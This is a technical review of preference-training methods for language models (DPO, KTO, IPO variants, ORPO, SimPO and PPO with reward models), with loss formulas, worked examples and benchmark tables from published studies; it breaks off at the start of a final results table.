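KTO also differs from DPO in which examples affect training most. DPO's gradient weight approaches 1 when the implicit reward strongly contradicts the label, while KTO's is largest near the reference point and shrinks in both directions. With β at 0.1, KTO's weight for a good answer 40 below the reference point is about 0.02, while DPO's weight for a pair with a margin of −40 is 0.98. KTO in effect ignores examples that strongly contradict the current policy. This helps if the label is wrong, but the policy may never learn from hard examples that are correctly labeled.

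### The experiments with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those used for SFT. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO was better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so on the 7 and 30 billion parameter models, but no different on Pythia. The two largest Llama models did as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Models trained with DPO without SFT gave rambling answers and invented whole conversations.

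The match at small sizes says little, because in the same set-up preference training of any kind gave almost no improvement over SFT on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A clearer difference emerged when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zephyr series on UltraFeedback:

| Test | After SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
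| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDi QA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

The gain of 13.5 points in mathematics is large, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and KTO lost about five points on TyDi QA. Tests of altered versions of the loss supported KTO's design. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one like DPO's lowered it by 11.

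To test KTO on unbalanced data, they discarded up to 90% of the good answers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and kept all the bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. As judged by GPT-4, the model trained with KTO beat the dataset's own answers 65% of the time, and the one trained with DPO beat them 60% of the time. When they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, KTO's rate was 63%. These rates have error bars of nearly four points either way, so they do not firmly show which method is better.

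Human judges saw a wider gap. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's 73% of the time and DPO's answer 62% of the time, a statistically significant difference. However, all of this data began as preferences. The researchers labeled every chosen answer good and every rejected one bad, which they admit is naive because both answers in a pair may be good. The experiments show that KTO does not need pairs, but they do not test it on approvals and complaints from users of a real product. KTO has still been used beyond chat. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

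Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for KTO's results, based on how it handles contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model makes B four times as likely as A. With β at 1, DPO's best policy still gives B 73% of the probability, whereas KTO with equal weights keeps raising A relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider favoring the majority's choice an advantage, but concede that it conflicts with many theories of fairness.

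The same proof also implies that if A and B are the only possible answers, KTO's push towards A weakens but never reverses, so the margin has no finite optimum even at 60% agreement. KTO therefore doesn't solve the problem that IPO addresses. Here KTO reduces the reference model's influence on the outcome, while IPO increases it.

### Wrong labels and conservative DPO

A more modest repair keeps DPO's pairs and allows for mistakes in the labels. Mistakes are costly in DPO because, as *ROPO* (2024) points out, a wrongly labelled pair can receive an especially large gradient weight just when the policy has learned to rank the answers correctly. Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers behind DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round and mixes the two possible losses:

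L = (1 − ε) · L_DPO(as labelled) + ε · L_DPO(reversed)

This is label smoothing, an old technique for training classifiers. The gradient weight becomes DPO's usual weight minus ε, so it reaches zero at a finite margin and then changes sign. When ε and β are both 0.1, that margin is 22. Conservative DPO removes the infinite optimum, as IPO does, while keeping the Bradley-Terry model.

In tests by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (*Provably Robust DPO*, 2024), a finite optimum did not protect against heavy noise. They used a film review task like the one in the DPO paper, again with GPT-2 Large, and randomly reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with noisy ones. With the noisy labels, conservative DPO scored 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

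Their own method, robust DPO, scored 0.99. It subtracts the reversed loss where conservative DPO adds it, and rescales the result:

L = [ (1 − ε) · L_DPO(as labelled) − ε · L_DPO(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over random reversals. The gradient weight for a single pair never falls to zero, so robust DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart without limit, which IPO and conservative DPO prevent. Robust DPO also performed best with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown, and conservative DPO again did worse than plain DPO.

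In the film review test, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed labels at random, at an error rate they chose. Human errors probably cluster on close calls, so their result does not show which remedy suits real data. Newer methods assess each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a separate weight for each example.

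### How DPO's defenders can reply

DPO's margin would become infinite only if training never stopped. In practice training does stop, and DPO's shrinking gradient weights meanwhile slow the margin's growth. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting. Early stopping also does much to keep a reward model's scores finite, so RLHF depends on a similar safeguard. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training after a finite number of steps, arguing that theories of full convergence describe practice poorly.

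Disagreement in the data is a second restraint. Each pair may have only one label, but a model generalises across similar pairs. If labellers prefer the more detailed answer in 80% of comparable cases, the other 20% push the model the other way, and a model that cannot memorise every pair settles on a finite margin. Chen and colleagues observed a related effect when they added near-ties to DPO's training data for translation and summarisation. The resulting policies stayed closer to the reference model. But they performed worse, which helps explain why developers remove such pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the recipe for Meta's Llama 3 discards pairs of similar quality, and that Alibaba's Qwen2 keeps only the answers that a reward model ranks highest and lowest. Such filtering brings the data closer to the unanimous case that worries IPO's proponents.

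Early stopping also has a drawback, because the learning rate and the number of steps then partly determine how far the policy moves, which β was meant to control in the derivation of DPO. IPO restores that role to β in principle, but *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that existing DPO-type methods, including DPO's descendants, still do not interpolate properly between the reference model and human preferences. Most users have stayed with DPO's original loss or at least start from it, since it remains the default in Hugging Face's library, where IPO is an option. Controlled comparisons are needed to show whether the alternatives produce better models when all the methods are tuned equally, and neither the IPO paper nor the KTO paper was meant to provide them.

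## The case for dropping the reference model: ORPO and SimPO

IPO and KTO change DPO's loss but still compare the policy with a frozen reference model. Two methods from spring 2024 drop the reference model. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) folds preference training into supervised fine-tuning, which leaves no fine-tuned model to serve as a reference. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) keeps the two stages separate but scores answers by the policy's own probabilities.

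### What the reference model costs

Without a reference model, each pair needs two passes through a network instead of DPO's four. This saves well under half the training time, because much of that time goes to computing the update, which only the policy needs. When Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SimPO took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. They acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory if it ran the reference model separately. Developers can also avoid most of the overhead by storing the reference probabilities before training.

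Another objection to DPO is that the score it optimizes in training differs from the one used to generate text. Its implicit reward depends on the reference model, but generation uses the policy alone. In almost half the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the rejected answer a higher likelihood per token.

This is not obviously a fault, since the optimal RLHF policy can do the same. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO at several values of β. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.005, the policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 50%, 61% and 70% of held-out pairs. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.0% to 16.3% and then fell to 12.4%, so the policy that ranked the most pairs correctly had the lowest win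 rate of the three.

### ORPO: one training stage instead of two

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) addresses a weakness of SFT. When Hong and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies from Anthropic HH, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose too. Both kinds of reply are dialogue, and the SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones, so ORPO adds a mild penalty on them.

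It first averages an answer's log-probability over its |y| tokens and converts the average back into a probability, from which it computes odds:

P(y) = exp( log π(y | x) / |y| )

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

The loss for a pair is

L = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

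Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −45. The averages per token are −0.8 and −0.9, which give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.41 and odds of 0.82 and 0.69. These probabilities describe a typical token, whereas the probability of the whole chosen answer is about 10^−35. The SFT term is 0.80. With λ at 0.1, the preference term adds only 0.06, so the loss is mostly ordinary SFT.

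ORPO starts from the pretrained model and combines SFT with preference training. A model that has not yet learned to write dialogue can suffer if training pushes rejected answers down hard, so Hong and colleagues chose to compare odds instead of probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the log of the ratio is 0.41 for probabilities and 0.81 for odds, so a smaller gap satisfies the odds version. When Hong and colleagues used plain probabilities, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4, but with odds it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

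ORPO's main results came from training on UltraFeedback alone. On AlpacaEval 2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 6.4% of comparisons after ORPO, compared with 0.8% after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B with ORPO won 9.4%, more than Meta's own RLHF-trained chat versions with 7 billion parameters (5.0%) and 13 billion (7.7%). The best Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO won 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a DPO model built on the same base.

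The last gap is small compared with the standard errors, which are about one point on each score, and the DPO baselines were weak. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every DPO run, and their Llama 2 DPO model produced answers they could not evaluate. In smaller experiments with OPT models, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's more often as model size increased. On Anthropic HH, this happened 42% of the time with 125 million parameters, 49% with 350 million and 71% with 1.3 billion.

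Liu and colleagues found that choosing a better β was enough for DPO to outperform ORPO. ORPO's single-stage training has also fared poorly. Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started from an SFT model, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, also recommend a separate SFT stage.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

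SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, keeps SFT as a separate first stage. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(chosen) / |chosen| − log π(rejected) / |rejected| ] − γ )

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the answers in tokens and γ is a target margin. RRHF had already scored answers by average log-probability. SimPO replaces RRHF's ranking loss with DPO's logistic one, adds γ and drops the SFT term.

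Averaging matters because summed log-probabilities penalise length. In the example above, the sums are −80 for the chosen answer and −45 for the rejected one, so the rejected answer appears far more likely because it is half as long. To reverse that order, training would have to close a gap of 35, which encourages the model to inflate the probability of long text. Per token, the chosen answer already scores higher, at −0.8 compared with −0.9.

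That per-token lead is only 0.1, and γ strengthens the push to widen it. With β at 2, the scaled lead is 0.2. Without γ, the loss would be 0.60 and the pair's gradient weight 0.45. Setting γ to 1 raises them to 1.17 and 0.69, and the weight falls to one half only when the per-token lead reaches γ/β, or 0.5. The loss keeps falling beyond that point, so γ does not cap the lead as IPO's target does.

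Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's length normalisation and its target margin, γ, by removing each in turn. With Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% without length normalisation, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%, and setting it too high also lowered it.

The claim that SimPO trains the quantity used in generation is only approximately true. Beam search keeps several partial answers and commonly ranks them by average log-probability. In the AlpacaEval tests, however, the models sampled one token at a time, which doesn't involve computing an average over the answer.

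The main comparison started from four models. The "base" models went through SFT on public conversations and were then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. The "instruct" models were chat models that Mistral and Meta had already tuned. Each instruct model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate preference model selected the best and worst as the training pair.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO | ArenaHard, DPO | ArenaHard, SimPO |
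|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

All figures are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled. SimPO beat DPO in every comparison, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 to 7.5 on ArenaHard. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which was unusual, but they searched twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO. SimPO's β and γ are also hard to choose for a new dataset, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO*.

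Better preference labels improved results more than switching the loss from DPO to SimPO. Using a stronger reward model to choose the preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the length-corrected win rate from 40.3% to 48.2% for DPO and from 44.7% to 53.7% for SimPO. With these labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%, so SimPO's remaining lead came from the length correction.

The most widely noticed result came from training Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO, but the two methods scored almost the same on ArenaHard, at 58.9% and 59.1%. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, the SimPO version moved Gemma from 36th to 25th place, and in September 2024 it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Those votes are evidence that the training as a whole helped, but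 they provide little evidence about the choice of loss, because Meng and colleagues did not submit the DPO version.

### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO's implicit reward sums the change in log-probability over all tokens instead of averaging it. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.02, an answer of 100 tokens gains 2 and one of 50 tokens gains 1. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the penalty that long answers start with, but long answers can still accumulate larger changes. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, training can lower the loss by favouring length.

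In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with Pythia 2.8B. The human data favored longer replies only slightly. Chosen replies in Anthropic HH averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, and for the TL;DR summaries the averages were 38 and 35. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer. On HH, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass over the data. The win rate also peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

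The cause appears to be answers that the training data do not cover. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with it on answers from the dataset. An offline direct loss can thus lead to the kind of over-optimisation seen with reward models, even without a separate one.

Park and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting α points of reward per token from the RLHF objective and repeating DPO's derivation. The result is

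L = −log σ( β · Δ + α · ( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )

With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a bonus of 0.5. This lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.38, so the pair changes the model less. If the chosen answer is shorter, the pair counts for more. At matched average lengths, models trained with this penalty and a small β had win rates up to 15 to 20 points higher than models trained with plain DPO and a β of 0.5. Compared with plain DPO at the same β, the penalty shortened answers but did not significantly change the win rate. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias toward longer ones may have hidden some of the benefit.

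### Length-normalised DPO

A simpler correction borrows SimPO's averaging and keeps the reference model:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) / |chosen| − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) / |rejected| ] )

A rise of 0.02 per token now counts as 0.02 however long the answer is. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. For two 50-token answers, a β of 5 here has the same effect as a β of 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

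This loss helps separate SimPO's two changes, length normalisation and dropping the reference model. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, its contribution would be equal for both answers and would cancel. SimPO is therefore length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference policy, plus γ. With the base version of Mistral 7B, length normalisation raised DPO's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%, so nearly all of SimPO's advantage there was available while keeping the reference model. With the instruct version, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%. Meng and colleagues point out that chosen answers were markedly longer only in the dataset used for the base version. That explains why normalisation did not help DPO with the instruct version, but it does not explain why SimPO did so well there, since SimPO also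 normalises.

Results from other groups favour keeping the reference model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a set of open models and training recipes, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) later adopted that loss, mostly with β at 5. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared SimPO with DPO on one dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model. The average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 62.4 with SimPO and to 63.4 with DPO. The largest gap was on AlpacaEval 2, the test SimPO had become known for, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO scored 36.1.

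### What limits drift without a reference model?

DPO inherits the restraint of the KL penalty through its reference model, but SimPO has no equivalent. SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, so it can fall while both answers become less likely and probability moves to text that nobody has judged. Meng and colleagues concede that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

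In their experiments, SimPO's developers found that a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know kept the KL divergence reasonably low. They saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly. But the method may be sensitive to its settings. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed with β at 0.1 and three passes over the data, settings that worked for DPO.

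After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. A further experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct traced this to the learning rate, the size of each update:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
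| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The released model, shown in the last row, achieved a record win rate but lost 21 points in mathematics. Halving the learning rate would have avoided nearly all of that loss. Gemma 2 showed almost no such trade-off.

A reference model does not always prevent forgetting either. In the original comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which used a different version of the mathematics test, the mathematics score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and 50.7 with SimPO. With ORPO, whose loss is mostly SFT, it fell only to 64.6. Adding an SFT term to a later SimPO run raised the mathematics score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

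Liu and colleagues tested the need for a reference model more directly. They removed it from DPO without adding length normalisation or an SFT term, and the result did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. They also found that the best β was well below the usual 0.1, although it could be set too low. Tulu 2 7B, an earlier model in the Tulu series, did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. These results support a weak constraint over none, but they do not rule out replacing the reference model with another constraint, as ORPO and SimPO do.

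The reference model also gives each pair its own target. DPO's margin is the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers minus the reference model's gap, which plays the role of SimPO's γ. If the reference model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability, the policy must widen the gap. If it gives the rejected answer a higher probability, the target is negative, and DPO's training signal weakens before the policy has learned to rank the two answers correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise, HyPO, which uses the reference model in the first case and ignores it in the second.

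## The case for keeping a separate reward model

Like DPO, the methods IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO do not use a reward model, and some researchers think this is the flaw in direct training. A reward model can grade the policy's new answers, which lets training correct mistakes that do not appear in the dataset. Most of the evidence for keeping the reward model comes from two studies published in 2024. PPO beat DPO by a wide margin on programming problems in one study and by about one point on general tests in the other.

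### Answers outside the dataset

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce every policy that minimises it. The proof assumes an idealised PPO that fits the reward model perfectly and then optimises the policy against it perfectly.

The proof of the first half starts with any reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible. The DPO loss of its optimal policy equals the reward model's own loss, by the same substitution that produced DPO. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because every policy's implicit reward is itself a possible reward model. This half gives PPO no advantage, and it implies that if PPO finds a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, that policy also minimises the DPO loss.

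The second half rests on an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, A over B:

| Answer | Reference model | PPO's solution | One of DPO's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| B (rejected) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C (never compared) | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability and never writes a third answer, C. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero, for any positive a, and does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread. A policy that gives A 10%, B 0% and C 90% therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when the policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference model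 never writes.

The example depends on the reference model giving C zero probability. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, and the equivalence theorem in the DPO paper assumes this. If the reference model instead gives C 1% and the other two answers 49.5% each, the reward model still has no data on C either. With β at 0.1, it has to score C only 0.61 points above A for the optimal PPO policy to write C nine times as often as A. When the reference model gives every answer some probability and the reward model can be any function, the two methods have in effect the same solutions.

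The theorem also describes the policies with the lowest loss, and training may never reach most of them. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO's updates would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, so C's probability would fall as A's rose. In a neural network, however, answers share parameters, so an update that raises A's score can also raise C's. Xu and colleagues observed this in small networks with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 11% to 23%. The reward model overrated such answers too, but PPO kept their probability low because it computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the policy. DPO has no such check on answers outside its dataset, and this practical difference is a better argument for PPO than the theorem.

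### Safety and dialogue

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after SFT on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Published evaluation models, which played no part in training, scored the results:

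| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO iterated four times | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

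The result in the first row is partly due to the set-up. The DPO paper advises SFT on the chosen answers when the model that wrote the data is not available, and Xu and colleagues skipped that step in their first run. Adding it closed only part of the gap, while PPO hardly needed it. Iterated DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new answers, which the current model writes and a learned reward model labels. The latest model then becomes the reference for the next round. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful.

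Poor data also hurt PPO. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe left only comparisons about safety, and the model trained with PPO often declined to respond. Its helpfulness score fell to −8.04, well below DPO's on the same data.

On Anthropic HH, the gap was narrower. An independent reward model gave PPO an average score of 0.718, iterated DPO 0.678, DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532. GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, though they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. They preferred PPO to iterated DPO by only 38 to 33.

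### Programming problems

The most striking results come from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model generated 1,000 programs, which were run on the public tests, and ten were then submitted to the hidden tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for the iterated DPO model and none for the DPO model. After one pass over the data, the DPO model was producing meaningless fragments of code.

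On APPS, another programming dataset, PPO's advantage grew with the size of the model. These are the shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| Code Llama | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO's coding runs did not use a learned reward model. PPO received 10 points for a program that passed all the tests and nothing otherwise. A policy cannot exploit such a grader the way it can exploit a reward model trained on noisy human choices. The results are therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning with a nearly perfect grader, but weak evidence that a reward model fitted to preferences is worth training. The same tests were also used to label the pairs for iterated DPO, so label quality cannot explain its failure. It more likely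 failed because some of the chosen answers did not come from the model. When none of the model's five attempts at an APPS problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset, which the model might never have written itself.

PPO also needed three fixes. The first rescales the advantages, which measure how far each outcome exceeded the value network's prediction, to a standard range. The second uses batches much larger than the original 64 answers. The third slowly updates the reference model toward the policy. On introductory APPS problems, plain PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Adding the fixes in that order raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. On dialogue they made almost no difference. The third fix also loosens the restraint that the three-answer example relied on, because a reference model that moves with the policy no longer keeps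 the policy near its starting point.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less. For the main results, they set its β to 0.1 and its learning rate to 0.000001, and tuned only the batch size. In a side test on dialogue, values of β between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, but they did not report trying smaller values of β or other learning rates.

### How much data, algorithm, reward model and prompts contribute

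Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison and tuned both methods in pilot experiments. For DPO they tried three values of β and three learning rates, and settled on a β of 0.01 and half of Xu and colleagues' learning rate. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model after SFT and averaged eleven tests, grouped into six categories. Adding one component at a time gave these scores:

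| Training | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on the best preference data | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same data, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The gain from the first step comes from both preference training and choosing good data, and the data clearly mattered. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5, well below the SFT model, to 61.0. The best data were UltraFeedback pairs chosen by averaging GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, rather than by its single overall score.

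Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, and PPO scored higher on all of them, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The average gain of 0.7 points is statistically significant, but results varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 1.3 higher in reasoning and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, which reduced safety under both methods but less under PPO. The average gain was 0.1 points on Anthropic HH, one of the two datasets on which Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead in conversation.

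Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model improved PPO only slightly, although a larger gain would be expected if the reward model is what makes PPO better. When the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best, the average on the relevant tests rose by 5.8 points with the small reward model and 10.3 with the large one. Yet PPO training with the large one added just 0.6 points to the overall average, mostly through mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. Another small reward model, trained on a wider mix of data, scored much higher on a standard test of reward models, 79.8 against 61.0, but produced a slightly worse policy.

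Extra prompts lowered the overall average, but when Ivison and colleagues aimed only to improve mathematics and used the questions from GSM8K's training set, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. PPO could use those questions without preference labels, which offline DPO would have needed. This is a clear practical advantage of having a reward model.

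The methods ranked in the same order on a second base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with a reward model of the same size averaged 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 65.8. On this model, though, the extra prompts lowered the average to 58.9.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes lasting performance gaps between them to the limits of real networks and datasets. If the reward model can express the true reward, the policy can express the optimal behaviour, and data are unlimited, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. If only the reward model can, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it finds the best policy available under the correct reward.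 If only the policy can, DPO has the advantage, because an inadequate reward model loses information that DPO would have used.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be weaker than the reward model more often than the reverse. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token in turn, and the right probability for each token depends on how well the answer is likely to turn out from there. DPO's target therefore combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so it can be complex even when the reward is simple.

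DPO can provably need more data than a method with a separate reward model. In one example, an answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n preference pairs, the error of a reward model that exploits this simplicity shrinks in proportion to (k · log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k · log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. These rates describe how the error scales and don't predict its size for a particular model. The faster rate requires an estimator that limits how many features the reward may use. For a version that is practical to compute, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which is no better than DPO's rate on large datasets.

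Experiments with GPT-2 Large agreed with the theory. When Shi and colleagues gave RLHF the true reward but froze half of the policy's layers, it beat an online version of DPO. When they restricted the reward model instead, DPO did better. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward models also captured the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. The models were small and the researchers deliberately weakened them, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

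Shi and colleagues also use the theory to reinterpret earlier results. They attribute PPO's success on Xu and colleagues' coding tasks to a perfect reward, and DPO's lead in Rafailov and colleagues' film review experiment to a weak reward model. The second explanation is incomplete because in that experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward.

### Newer comparisons

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, included DPO and PPO as baselines for an algorithm of their own. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on three tasks, with three runs per method. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each method's best checkpoint beat the SFT model:

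| Method | TL;DR summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
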